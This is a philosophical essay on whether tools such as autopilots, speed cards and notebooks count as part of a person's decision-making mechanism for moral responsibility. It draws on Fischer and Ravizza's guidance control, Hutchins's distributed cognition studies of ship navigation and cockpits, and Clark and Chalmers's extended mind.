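# Extended and distributed cognition in theories of responsibility for what people do with machines

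## Guidance control and where a person's mechanism ends

Nearly all theories of moral responsibility require some kind of control for a person to be open to praise or blame for something. Theories of extended and distributed cognition concern where thinking happens, and whether notebooks, instruments and other people can be parts of it. Both matter when someone acts with the help of a machine, because judging whether a person controlled an outcome requires deciding what counts as that person's own decision-making. Some philosophers of mind would count much more than the brain.

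An airline pilot is landing a jet in fog. Two radio beams from the airfield mark the line and slope of the approach. An onboard receiver picks them up, the autopilot steers along them, and a linked system controls the throttles. The pilot set this up some minutes earlier. Now she watches the displays, and at a certain height she decides whether to let the landing continue or press the switch for a go-around, which sends the jet back up for another try. She lets it continue, and she has hardly moved by the time the wheels touch the runway.

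Most people would say that she landed the plane, but it is harder to say which parts of the process were hers. Presumably the decision at the set height was hers. But she based it on a position she read off a screen, and a computer made hundreds of small corrections to the jet's pitch and bank without her knowing of any one of them.

In *Responsibility for Consequences*, a chapter of their book *Responsibility and Control*, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) call the control that responsibility requires "guidance control". A person has guidance control over an action when it comes from their own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. By "mechanism" they mean simply the process that actually leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. The book defends compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for what they do even if earlier causes determine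 it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism, many regard the book's theory as the gold standard of that view today.

### Why the power to do otherwise drops out

Fischer and Ravizza reject the older view that people are responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Fischer calls the power to do otherwise regulative control. Their argument starts from a kind of case that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. In the version in *The Inevitable* (Fischer and Ravizza 1992), Sam plans to murder the mayor of his town. His friend Jack also wants the mayor dead, but worries that Sam might waver, and has secretly put a device in Sam's brain that lets Jack make him go through with it. Sam never wavers. He shoots the mayor for his own reasons, and the device only monitors him. Sam could not have done otherwise, yet he is surely to blame. Jack's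 intervention would have excused him, but Jack never intervened.

This case is a problem for anyone who also thinks that responsible people respond to reasons. With Jack's device in his head, Sam does not respond to reasons at all, because he would shoot the mayor even if he had the best possible reason not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the solution was to ask whether the mechanism behind the action responds to reasons, rather than whether the agent does. The mechanism consists of the agent's features that actually produced the action. Jack's device played no part in producing it, so we can leave the device out when we ask what would have happened had the reasons been different. These imagined alternatives are only evidence of a disposition of the actual process, and the account does not claim that Sam could have brought them about.

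The same applies in the cockpit. Suppose the jet's software would have locked out the go-around switch if the pilot had reached for it, but she never did. She is still responsible for letting the landing continue, and the lock was not part of the mechanism she acted from, even though it was wired to her controls. The autopilot is different because it was running the whole time. Frankfurt's cases give a reason to leave idle machinery out of the mechanism, but they don't help decide whether running machinery is part of it.

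### Recognising reasons and acting on them

To work out how responsive the mechanism must be, Fischer and Ravizza began with two extremes. *Strong* reasons-responsiveness means that if the same kind of mechanism were operating and there were sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise the reason, choose accordingly and act on the choice. *Weak* reasons-responsiveness means that in at least one possible scenario with the same laws of nature, that kind of mechanism operates and the agent has a reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason.

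The strong version is too demanding. A pilot who knows that she ought to go around, but lands because she wants to get home, has failed to act on a sufficient reason, and we blame people like her. In 1992 Fischer and Ravizza settled for the weak version, but by the time of their 1998 book they thought it too permissive. A pilot who would break off a landing if the flight number were prime, and for no other reason, would satisfy it. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, another chapter of that book, they therefore separate recognising reasons (receptivity) from choosing in accordance with them (reactivity), and hold receptivity to a stricter standard. The result is *moderate* reasons-responsiveness. When acting from this mechanism, the agent must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, and some of those reasons must be moral. Someone who sees a twenty-knot crosswind as a reason to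 go around, but not a thirty-knot one, has no such pattern. Reactivity requires only one possible case in which the agent acts on a sufficient reason to do otherwise.

The philosopher Alfred Mele pointed out that reacting to a reason in one case is very little to require. He imagined Fred, whose fear of leaving his house is so strong that he has not gone out for ten years and misses his daughter's wedding. Fred would run outside if the house were on fire, so his mechanism reacts to at least one reason, and on Fischer and Ravizza's account he is responsible for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept this result. They hold that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason has the general capacity to react to others, including the one the agent actually faced. They add that being responsible, in their sense, is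 only being a candidate for praise or blame, and that they would not blame Fred.

That reply keeps the theory consistent, but it makes the requirement for reactivity so weak that few people fail it. People with addictions used to be the standard example of those who do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* lists Fischer and Ravizza among the philosophers who have taken addictive desires to be irresistible, but it also reports evidence that people with addictions hold off when a police officer is standing next to them and can be persuaded to forgo a drug by modest payments. By the one-case standard, they are reactive. The theory therefore depends mostly on receptivity. This matters for anyone who works with machines, because what a pilot in fog can recognise as a reason depends largely on what her displays show.

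### Making a mechanism one's own

A mechanism can respond to reasons and still not belong to the person who acts from it. Fischer and Ravizza discuss Judith, who has been peaceful all her life until scientists, without her knowledge, implant in her an extremely strong urge to hit a friend. She could resist the urge, and would if that were the only way to save the earth from nuclear annihilation, so the mechanism passes the same test of responsiveness as Fred's. Yet when she hits her friend, Fischer and Ravizza do not think she is responsible, because the mechanism is not hers.

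What would make it hers is a process that they call taking responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, summarise its three parts from the book:

- the agent sees that her decisions have certain effects in the world;
- she realises that other people may respond to her morally on account of those effects;
- she bases both of these views on her evidence in an appropriate way.

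In the original theory, the second part is a little stronger than this wording suggests. The agent must see herself as a *fair* target of such reactions, not merely expect them, so someone who expects resentment but thinks it misplaced has not taken responsibility.

Taking ownership of a mechanism is a process that takes time, so ownership depends on the person's history. *Taking Responsibility*, a chapter of Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 book, describes this process as one that must already have happened for the person to be responsible now. Two people with exactly the same dispositions at the moment of action could differ in responsibility because one of them acquired those dispositions through surgery. If Judith found out about her surgery and accepted the new urge as part of how she acts, the mechanism would become hers from then on. A person does not have to take ownership again for each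 decision. Ovenden's *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018) describes the attitude as one that the agent takes towards processes of a certain kind, seeing herself as the agent of whatever behaviour they produce.

One detail of the ownership condition that bears on tools is how much the agent must know. Fischer and Ravizza say that their way of telling mechanisms apart "does not require that the agent know everything" about where a mechanism's inputs come from or how it works inside. This is reasonable, since nobody knows much about the workings of her own visual cortex, but it also means a pilot's ignorance of the autopilot's code does not by itself keep the autopilot out of her mechanism. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She cannot predict the result, but she still has to accept that others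 will hold her to account for it.

Fischer and Ravizza mention a sailor whose rudder has broken through no fault of his own. Once he knows, they call him "passive" about where the boat heads, and its course no longer expresses anything about him. The rudder is outside his head, but they do not say that a working rudder is part of his mechanism, and the example does not require it. Still, a pilot could come to think of an automated landing much as the sailor thinks of his drift, as something that happens while she sits there. On a theory with a subjective condition, that attitude would matter to her responsibility even if the go-around switch worked perfectly.

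### What stays fixed and what may vary

To judge whether a mechanism responds to reasons, one imagines scenarios in which the mechanism is the same but the reasons differ, and works out what the agent would have done. Where the mechanism's boundary lies therefore determines what must stay the same across these scenarios and what may change.

When a person acts with a machine, the boundary of the mechanism can be drawn in two obvious places. The *narrow mechanism* includes only the person and treats the machine as part of the environment. The *wide mechanism* includes both. Suppose a maintenance truck has strayed onto the runway, hidden by fog, and nothing on board the jet can detect trucks. With the narrow mechanism, the displays are part of the circumstances, so we can imagine them showing a truck. The pilot would then see it and go around, which means her own capacity to recognise trucks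 as reasons is intact. With the wide mechanism, we hold fixed the equipment's inability to detect trucks, so the jet would land however many were on the runway. The wide mechanism might still count as moderately responsive overall, because it would register a crosswind or a failed engine, but it cannot respond to trucks as the narrow one can.

If the jet hits the truck, nobody will want to blame the pilot on either the narrow or the wide drawing of her mechanism, but the reason for excusing her differs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists hold that to be responsible, a person must have control and must also know what she is doing and what moral reasons bear on it. On the narrow drawing, the pilot's control was intact but she lacked knowledge. On the wide drawing, one can say that the process she acted from was itself defective. Engineers, accident investigators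 and her employer would have reason to care about the difference.

Where the boundary is drawn can also change the verdict in the other direction. Suppose the pilot faints on the approach, and the software detects that the jet has drifted off the beam and begins a go-around. The wide mechanism has responded to an excellent reason, even though the narrow mechanism has stopped working.

Fischer and Ravizza have no rule for telling mechanisms apart. In 1992 they wrote that they could not develop an explicit account of how to do so, and that it was enough to note that Sam's deliberation and Jack's electronic stimulation are intuitively of different sorts. Eight years later, when Michael Bratman pressed them on Judith's case, they replied, "We do not have a well worked-out theory of mechanism individuation." They rely on what seem natural ways of dividing mechanisms and try to apply them consistently.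 They ask the reader to check whether they have been consistent and to judge the theory by how well it resolves the hard cases.

There is a reasonable defence of relying on intuition here. Fischer and Ravizza observe, about the parallel problem of telling causal processes apart, that if we are unsure about responsibility in just those cases where we are unsure about the process, then the vagueness of the theory matches the vagueness of the thing it describes. That works well enough for brain implants, where almost everyone sorts the cases the same way. It works less well for automated landings, which are routine, because competent people disagree about how much of the landing the pilot does, and that is the boundary intuition was supposed to supply. Even Fischer and Ravizza's clearest contrast needs care outside the clinic. They count practical reasoning as different in kind from ordinary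 practical reasoning when direct electronic manipulation processes its inputs, but electronics process nearly all of a pilot's inputs in fog. Presumably they object to Judith's scientists because the scientists secretly bypassed her, not because they used electronics.

The theory's defenders tend to draw the boundary of the mechanism narrowly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who want to widen it, acknowledge that Fischer and Ravizza primarily have in mind the mechanisms of an individual mind or brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes the mechanism as a narrower selection from all the features that make up the agent. If that is right, a mechanism can never extend beyond the person it belongs to. But someone who thinks that the agent already includes some of her tools can accept this definition unchanged, so it does not settle whether a mechanism can include tools.

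### Responsibility for what happens outside the body

On Fischer and Ravizza's account, the pilot can be responsible for the landing even if the autopilot is not part of her mechanism, because they treat responsibility for consequences separately from responsibility for actions. Their example is the *Exxon Valdez*, the tanker that ran aground and spilled its oil. The captain was presumably responsible for how he steered, but people mainly want to know whether he was responsible for the oil slick.

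Fischer and Ravizza divide the sequence that leads to a consequence into two stages. An inner mechanism leads to a bodily movement, and an outer process leads from the movement to an event in the world. Suppose that a person does A through a mechanism of type M, and that A brings about a consequence C through a process of type P. The whole sequence is responsive if there is some other action, A*, for which two things are true:

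1. There is a possible scenario in which a mechanism of type M operates, the person has reason to do A*, and the person does A*.
2. If the person did A*, a process of type P took place, and no new "triggering event" occurred, then C would not occur.

A triggering event is one that would start its own causal chain leading to C. The clause about such events lets us ignore Jack again. If Sam had not squeezed the trigger and Jack had also stayed out of it, the mayor would have lived. Sam is therefore responsible for the fact that somebody shot the mayor, even though he could not have prevented it. The 1992 definition requires only weak responsiveness in the inner stage, while the book requires moderate responsiveness instead. The person must also not bring about the consequence solely because she believes she cannot prevent it.

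In their contrasting case, Elizabeth has already launched a missile at Washington. Joan cannot make it miss the city, but she can deflect it onto a less crowded part, and she does. Her inner mechanism works properly, and she is responsible for the fact that this district was hit rather than another. She is not responsible for the fact that Washington was hit, because the outer process is not sensitive to anything she might do.

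The landing is now much easier to analyze. The pilot's inner mechanism ends at her hand, which she keeps off the switch. The outer process runs through the switch, the autopilot and the control surfaces to the runway. If she had pressed the switch and the same equipment had worked as usual, the jet would have climbed away. So the outer process is sensitive to what she does, and she is responsible for the landing if she meets the conditions on ownership and knowledge. This conclusion doesn't require the autopilot to be part of anybody's mind. If the switch had been dead all along, she would be in Joan's position, responsible for leaving it alone but not for the fact that the jet came down. Oddly, if the switch worked but had a hidden lock that would have sprung only when she touched it, she would again be responsible for the landing, at least if the springing of the lock counts as a triggering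 event. Fischer and Ravizza concede that this notion is "fuzzy around the edges" and depends on the purposes of whoever is applying it, so the boundary of the outer stage is unclear too.

Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control can also trace responsibility to something a person did earlier. Mele had raised the case of Betty, a deep sleeper who fails to mow the lawn by nine. She performs no action while she lies still, and Fischer and Ravizza suggest treating her lying still as a consequence of something she did before, such as setting the alarm for half past nine. Much automation is likewise set in advance and left to run. A pilot who arms such a system could be responsible for what follows because they armed it.

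The outer stage, however, covers only what comes after the movement. It includes the autopilot's steering but not the displays, which inform the pilot before she decides anything. Someone who wants to keep the narrow mechanism has to treat the displays as part of the world that gives the pilot reasons, like the view through the windscreen. Someone who finds that strained, because the instruments have already filtered, combined and interpreted the raw signals, will be tempted to include the displays in the inner mechanism. Theories of cognition have most to offer on this input side.

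### Being a cause and being a part

A cause of a process starts it, sustains it or changes its course, while a part of a process is one of the things it consists of. The pilot's recollection of the crosswind limit was a step in her reasoning. The coffee she drank at four in the morning was a cause of her good judgement at five, but not a step in her reasoning. She might have decided differently without either one, so this kind of dependence does not distinguish parts from causes. She could not have landed in fog without her displays, but that alone does not make them part of her thinking.

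Three positions in the study of the mind differ on how tools relate to thinking. *Extended cognition*, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended in 1998, is the view that some tools are literally parts of an individual's cognitive process, as a notebook might be for a man whose memory is failing. *Embedded cognition* is the rival view that tools support and shape a person's thinking without being parts of it. *Distributed cognition*, the approach of the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, treats a group of people and their instruments as one information-processing system.

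The embedded view fits the narrow mechanism, and on the two-stage account it does not excuse the pilot merely because a machine flew the jet. If the extended view is true of her displays, that gives some support to the wide mechanism, but Fischer and Ravizza would still ask whether the enlarged process recognises reasons in an intelligible pattern and whether the pilot has ever taken responsibility for it. The autopilot's causal contribution cannot replace these conditions. Even a gust of wind can be causally responsible for something, and Fischer (2010), in *Responsibility and Autonomy*, lists causal responsibility as just one of several kinds of responsibility.

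Distributed cognition is the hardest of the three to fit into the theory because the system Hutchins describes includes several people, and Fischer and Ravizza say that their definition of a responsive sequence applies to one person at a time. They do consider two assassins who, unknown to each other, shoot a president at the same instant, and they say that each is at least partly responsible. They suggest that in judging either one we might have to bracket what the other did, but they find the matter too complex to pursue. An airliner, by contrast, usually has two pilots who are well aware of each other and share the monitoring, the calling out of numbers and the decision to land.

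## Hutchins's studies of ship navigation and cockpits, to 1995

Navy navigators divide their work in much the same way. Hutchins (1995) recalls in *Cognition in the Wild* that he boarded a US Navy ship in 1980 to find out what the operators of its steam plant knew, but the navigators on the bridge caught his attention. When he began a proper study in 1984, he still meant to find out how individuals think at work. After his first period at sea, he realised how much it mattered that the team shared the thinking.

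### From the person to the team

Cognitive scientists usually ask how a person represents information and what processes turn one representation into another. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, a paper from the same year as the book, Hutchins asks the same questions about an airliner's cockpit, including its pilots, instruments and paperwork. He does this partly because a researcher can see a printed card or hear a number spoken aloud, but can only infer what goes on inside a pilot's head. He also thinks that the larger system has properties that even a complete theory of individual memory would not explain. The book gives some support for this from computer simulations of groups of simple neural networks, in which more communication among the networks did not always help.

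On Hutchins's approach, a cockpit is a cognitive system if we can explain what it does by following representations as they move through it. We don't first have to decide whether a dial could be part of a mind, which is the question that Clark and Chalmers's parity principle addresses.

The approach also lets a researcher draw the system's boundary in more than one place. One chapter of Hutchins's book treats a navigator with a single tool as the system, and the next expands it to the whole team. This is sensible for research, but Fischer and Ravizza's test requires the boundary to stay fixed while we vary the reasons. The unit that explains how the ship's position gets onto the chart may not be the right one for judging the navigator's responsibility.

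### A fix every three minutes

Out at sea, one person can usually keep track of where a ship is. Near a port the work may be too much for one person, so a team takes over. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe the routine on the helicopter carrier that the book calls the *Palau*. Up to ten people take part, and they usually repeat the cycle every three minutes:

1. One of them announces over the intercom that it is time to take bearings.
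2. Two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks through a device with a scale linked to the gyrocompass, which finds true north. The scale gives the direction, or bearing, of each landmark.
3. They report the numbers over the intercom to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
4. A plotter uses a tool like a protractor to draw a line on the chart for each bearing. The ship is in the small triangle where the three lines cross.

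Meanwhile someone else measures the depth of the water, and the team periodically compares the result with radar and other readings. Nobody is aware of everything at once. A bearing taker has to find the landmark, read the scale at the right moment and report the number without talking over anyone else.

For *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins observed navigation teams on several ships and recorded some of them on audio and video. They found surprisingly high rates of error, but the teams detected and corrected virtually all of the errors themselves. The teams could do this partly because two lines are enough to give a position, so the third works as a check. If one of the bearings is wrong, the plotter can see that the triangle formed by the three lines is larger.

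According to Seifert and Hutchins, to catch an error a person needs access to it or to some sign of it, knowledge of what to expect, enough attention, and a suitable perspective. Navy careers help with the knowledge, because sailors start by taking bearings and move up through the jobs in the same order as the information does, so whoever receives a bad bearing has usually done the job that produced it. Perspective is more of a problem, because the plotter sees 245 as a direction across the harbour, while a bearing taker may see just three digits on a scale. Bearing takers often passed on readings that they could have recognised as wrong if they had thought of them as directions.

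### Losing the gyrocompass

Once, as the *Palau* was entering harbour, an engineering breakdown disabled its gyrocompass. The bearing takers could still measure the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow, but the team now had to work out the true bearing by arithmetic:

true bearing = C + D + V + RB

C is the ship's heading on the magnetic compass. D, the deviation, corrects for the ship's own magnetism and changes with the heading. V, the variation, corrects for the difference between magnetic north and true north. RB, the relative bearing, is the angle from the bow to the landmark. For example, if the heading is 65 degrees, the deviation 2 and the variation 14, a landmark with a relative bearing of 120 degrees has a true bearing of 201 degrees.

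Working this out from scratch for three landmarks takes nine additions. But the first three terms are the same for every landmark sighted from one position, so the team could add them once, then add each relative bearing to the total, 81. This takes five additions.

At first the plotter did the arithmetic in his head. After the twelfth calculation he couldn't keep up and got a calculator, and during the sixteenth he gave it to the recorder and told him what to add. The calculator made the two men neither faster nor more accurate, but it changed how they shared the work. They left out the deviation for the first 24 calculations, until they realised that this was causing a huge error in some results. Only after thirty-odd calculations did they consistently add the compass heading, deviation and variation first and save the result. Around the forty-second they began calling it the "total".

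According to UCSD's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 8*, a reading guide to the chapter about this episode, the team tried 13 orderings of the terms without being guided by any picture of its overall activity. People often started from whichever number they had in mind or had just heard. Hutchins (1991) concludes in *Organizing Work by Adaptation* that the solution was "discovered by the organization itself" before any of the participants discovered it.

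"Discovered" is a strong word for this, since the episode supports only the claim that a good division of labour was in place before anyone on the team could have described it. Hutchins accepts that the crew consciously thought through some parts of the change, and this is one incident on one ship. Still, it is a good counterexample to the assumption that a sensible arrangement of people and tools must have had a designer. If such an arrangement later causes harm, there may be no one who planned it.

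### A landing with the 122,000-pound card

The cockpit study describes how crews slow an airliner to land, which they do on nearly every flight. An airliner's wings are shaped for high speed, so the crew extends panels called slats at the front of the wing and flaps at the back to fly slowly enough. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which is higher when the aircraft is heavier. Below a certain speed the wing stalls and the aircraft loses height, which is dangerous near the ground.

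On the MD-80, a mid-sized jet, the crew looks up these speeds about 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when they are not yet too busy. Suppose the display of the aircraft's gross weight reads 121,600 pounds. The pilot who is not flying has a booklet of speed cards, usually one for every 2,000 pounds. He opens it at the card for 122,000 pounds and puts it where both pilots can see it. He reads out the speeds and the flying pilot reads them back. Each of them then slides four markers, which pilots call speed bugs, around the edge of their own airspeed dial:

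- 227 knots, the minimum speed with slats and flaps retracted
- 177 knots, the minimum with only the slats extended
- 152 knots, the minimum with the slats extended and the flaps at 15 degrees
- 128 knots, the landing speed with the slats extended and the flaps at 40 degrees

As the jet slows and the needle nears 227, the flying pilot calls for the slats and the other pilot moves the handle. They do the same for the later settings. During the final approach, each pilot compares the markers on their own dial with those on the other pilot's dial and with the card. The captain might then say, "Set on the left and cross-checked," and the first officer might say the same for the right. At 500 feet, the pilot who is not flying calls out the height, the difference from the target speed and the rate of descent.

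If he picked the card for 112,000 pounds by mistake, most of the checks would miss the error. Minimum speeds rise roughly with the square root of weight, so the landing speed on that card would be about 123 knots instead of 128, and the highest marker would be nearly 10 knots too low.

| Check | What the pilots compare | Would it expose the wrong card? |
|---|---|---|
| Read-back | The speeds one pilot read out and the speeds the other heard | No |
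| Final checklist | Each dial with the other dial and with the card | No |
| Call at 500 feet | The needle with a target speed that presumably came from the same card | No |
| Weight comparison | The weight on the card with the gross-weight display | Yes, if the display is right |
| Experience | The speeds on the card with what the pilots remember as normal | Perhaps |

The read-back and the checklist still catch misheard numbers and misplaced markers. Hutchins (1999), in *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, explains that detecting an error requires comparing two or more representations of the same thing. To catch the wrong card, at least one of those representations has to come from somewhere other than the card. The gross-weight display is just above the card's usual place, so the comparison is easy, but the procedures in the study make it possible without requiring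 it. Hutchins suggests that the number of extra checks pilots make may depend on how much time they have and whether they feel things are going well. A relaxed crew might therefore skip the one check that would reliably expose this mistake.

The 1999 report also describes an airline's procedure for changing altitude. One pilot sets the new altitude, announces it and points to the number until the other reads it aloud. Hutchins counts eight opportunities to catch an error, compared with four in the standard procedure. Both pilots listen to air traffic control whenever possible, so each may have heard the instruction separately. The eight checks would be much less useful if they all relied on what one pilot had misheard.

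Hutchins took the MD-80 procedures from an airline's operations manual. He had also observed over 100 flights from the cockpit, analysed recordings of crews in simulators, and earned a commercial pilot's certificate. He calls his description a "somewhat stylized account" and leaves out extended examples from real flights because he thinks the technical detail would overwhelm readers who don't fly. The paper is good evidence of how the parts of the task fit together, but it doesn't report how often crews pick the wrong card or which checks catch the mistake. The ship studies rely more directly on recordings of events, so they are better evidence of what people do when something goes wrong.

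### What the markers do

Hutchins concludes that the speed markers are part of the process by which the cockpit remembers speeds, and that it is a mistake to call them an aid to the pilot's memory, as most people would. Without the markers, a pilot has to recall the right speed, find it on the dial, read the needle and compare the two. With them, she only has to see how close the needle is to a marker. The markers replace a task of recalling and reading with one of judging distance, so they don't improve her memory.

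Another pointer, which shows the target speed, works in a similar way. Its base is about ten knots wide, so pilots can tell that the jet is within five knots of the target if the needle points at any part of it. The designers had not planned this use. An engineer told Hutchins that on the Boeing 757 and 767 the base is this wide so that it never hides more than one of the large marks on the scale.

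The claim that the markers leave the pilots' own memories unchanged is a bit too strong. Hutchins says that reading, hearing and setting the speeds may help the pilots retain them, though he can't tell how well or for how long. Whether the cockpit remembers depends on what counts as memory. Hutchins uses the word because the crew creates a representation inside the system, saves it and later uses it to organise what they do. In that sense the cockpit has a memory, and so does a household with a shopping list on the fridge. Someone who holds the embedded view could accept all his observations and say that the pilots have arranged their surroundings to have less to remember.

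Suppose the crew with the wrong card stalls on the approach. If the mechanism includes only the pilots, it can recognise a low speed as a reason to speed up, but the pilots' markers are set to the wrong speeds. If it also includes the card and the markers, the process that was supposed to register a low speed is faulty. One of the pilots chose the card half an hour earlier, during a quiet part of the flight, and could have compared the weight on it with the aircraft's. We can ask whether he is to blame for that choice without deciding whether the card was part of anybody's memory.

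### Systems with one centre, several or none

Heersmink (2016), in *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality*, reports that in 2014 Hutchins contrasted his approach, distributed cognition, with extended cognition. Extended cognition starts from a person who assembles and controls the enlarged system, like the man with the notebook. Distributed cognition does not assume that there is such a person. On this view, the relative density of information flow determines a system's centres and boundaries, and a system can have one clear centre, several or none.

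A navigator working alone at sea is plausibly a system with one centre of control. The two pilots of an MD-80 might form a system with two. The reorganisation of the *Palau* team's arithmetic may have had no centre, since each person was adjusting to what the other had just done. Heersmink argues that distributed systems without central control are not agents, because there is no central agent whose intentions they carry out. It is also disputed whether we could still blame such a system as a whole.

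The flow of information is not a safe guide to responsibility, because the person with the most information may not be the one in charge. On a navy ship the bearings go to the plotter, but Seifert and Hutchins note that the conning officer is responsible for the ship's movement. He may handle far fewer numbers than the plotter does. Something similar can happen in a cockpit. Hutchins mentions captains who found it hard to supervise their first officers' use of the flight computer, because each pilot's control unit is difficult to see from the other's seat. These captains still had authority over the flight but lacked some of the information they needed to use it. A study of information flow can reveal such a problem, which would be relevant to judging a captain, but the study would not show who ought to have been in charge.

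### Correcting errors and responding to moral reasons

Error correction resembles reasons-responsiveness in some ways. An unusually large triangle is a reason to take the bearings again, and a good team will notice it and do so. If the bearings had agreed, the team would have carried on. So the team responds to at least one kind of reason in an understandable pattern, which gives some support to treating it as a wide mechanism.

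For guidance control, though, some of the reasons must be moral. Suppose the *Palau* is taking food to a flooded town, and then suppose it is instead taking soldiers to massacre the people there. In the second case, everyone on board has an overwhelming reason to stop, but the procedure for fixing the ship's position doesn't depend on the purpose of the voyage. The three lines cross on the chart as before, and the team can catch a bad bearing just as reliably.

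The same is true of the speed markers. If a passenger has a heart attack during the descent, the pilots have a moral reason to land sooner, and they may ask for a more direct approach. The markers should stay where they are, because the right speeds depend on the aircraft's weight. The pilots respond to the passenger's condition and then use the cockpit's equipment to carry out their decision.

Because people are part of the system, it might be able to respond to moral reasons through them, but only if their responses change what the system does. A recorder who found out about the massacre could refuse to write down any more bearings. Hutchins's account allows for this, since he says that a computational description cannot capture everything about the people in the team. But if another sailor takes over the log and the ship reaches the town on time, only the recorder has responded to the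 reason.

Researchers could partly find out by observation whether a team would respond to moral reasons, and the four conditions for catching errors are a good place to start. If a bearing taker is the first to see a swimmer in the ship's path, he has access to the fact and knows that it matters, but he must also be paying attention to something other than the landmark and think that reporting swimmers is part of his job. Someone must then get the message to the conning officer over an intercom busy with numbers. Seifert and Hutchins studied how teams deal with mistakes in navigation, and a team that is excellent at this could still be bad at passing on news of a swimmer.

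Even a system that responded to moral reasons would still need to be someone's own mechanism. Seifert and Hutchins say that each member of the navigation teams seemed to take responsibility for every part of the process to which he could contribute. This is close to what Fischer and Ravizza mean by taking responsibility, but Seifert and Hutchins's evidence is that the sailors monitored and corrected one another. A sailor could do that conscientiously and still think that only the conning officer could fairly be blamed if the ship ran aground.

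The new way of sharing the arithmetic on the *Palau* is even harder to assign to an owner. Owning a mechanism requires seeing oneself in some way as the source of what it produces, and the plotter and recorder were slipping into an arrangement that neither had planned. The crew did not need to know its details to own it, just as a pilot does not need to know the autopilot's code. The plotter and recorder could have taken ownership more easily once they had settled into the routine and had the word "total" for part of it.

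In Keller and Bazerman's symposium, the sociologist Bruno Latour praises Hutchins for taking so much out of the individual mind, but calls him naive for expecting psychologists to give up the older picture just because the evidence is against it. In Latour's view, the point of psychology was always to put cognition inside a conscious, responsible individual, not to describe events. This may be unfair to psychologists, but it shows a gap in the argument from distributed cognition to responsibility. Showing that a team shares the work of thinking does not show that it shares responsibility in the same way, or that anyone's share of the blame matches their share of the computation.

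The conning officer uses the whole system's results and has authority over the ship's course, so he might seem the best candidate for owning it. He could accept that others may fairly blame him for acting on a bad fix. But if his mechanism includes the whole team, the recorder is both a component of the conning officer's decision-making and a person with his own mechanism, whom others can blame for writing down the wrong number. Instruments don't raise this problem, so the case for a wide mechanism is easier to assess with one person and her tools.

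## The parity principle and the disputes after 1998

In the computer game Tetris, shapes fall down the screen and the player has to fit them into slots. To find out whether a shape fits, she can rotate it in her imagination or press a button that rotates it on the screen. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, cite David Kirsh and Paul Maglio's measurements of how long each takes. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including 200 to select the button. Kirsh and Maglio found that players often press it to learn whether the shape fits, before they are ready to place it. They call this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to help someone think.

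Clark and Chalmers compare three players. One rotates shapes only in her imagination, and another can also press a button that makes the computer rotate them. The third, a future player, has a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would probably count the implant's work as part of her thinking. Yet the button and the implant do the same computational job, and in both cases the player has to choose whether to use it. The remaining difference is that the implant is inside her skull, and treating that as decisive would beg the question.

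Clark and Chalmers generalise from these cases to the parity principle. While someone is working on a task, any part of the world that functions as a process we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head is part of the cognitive process. The principle only rules out location as a criterion for what counts as thinking, so the outer process need not work like anything in the brain.

Clark and Chalmers answer the objection that real thinking is whatever a person can do anywhere, without equipment. They reply that the test is whether the resource is reliably available when the person needs it. A calculator that someone always carries meets this test about as well as her brain does, since sleep and drink sometimes make the brain unavailable too.

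### Otto and Inga

Clark and Chalmers argue separately from the Tetris case that beliefs, too, can extend outside the head. They describe two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He looks up the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street too.

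Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, ready to guide her. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opens his notebook. They reject the view that he believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a belief about the museum when he read it. That view, they argue, adds an unnecessary step to every explanation of what Otto does. Nobody explains Inga's walk by her belief that her memory contains the address, because she simply uses her memory, and they think Otto uses his notebook with as little thought.

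Clark and Chalmers also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote the wrong address, 51st Street, in his notebook. He therefore walks to 51st Street. They conclude that the two men have different beliefs, although the only difference between them is in their notebooks.

Few notebooks are as important to their owners as Otto's is to him. Four features of his case make the notion of an extended belief fit it so well:

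- Otto uses the notebook constantly, and rarely acts on a matter that it covers without consulting it.
- The information is readily available to him.
- He automatically trusts what he reads there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last of these is necessary, because people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They accept that some cases will have no clear answer.

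Near the end of the paper, Clark and Chalmers remark that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with the person. Tearing pages out of Otto's notebook would then be more like damaging his memory than damaging his property. This concerns how other people should treat Otto. It does not follow that he is responsible for what he does with the notebook, since people can wrong a newborn baby, who is not responsible for anything.

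### From parity to a wide mechanism

Clark and Chalmers do not discuss guidance control. To use their view to widen a person's mechanism, one needs an argument with four premises:

1. The tool is part of the person's cognitive process.
2. That process produces the action.
3. Whatever is part of the process that produces the action is part of the mechanism.
4. The enlarged mechanism is still the person's own.

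If all four are true, the person acts from a wide mechanism of her own. She has guidance control if that mechanism is also moderately reasons-responsive.

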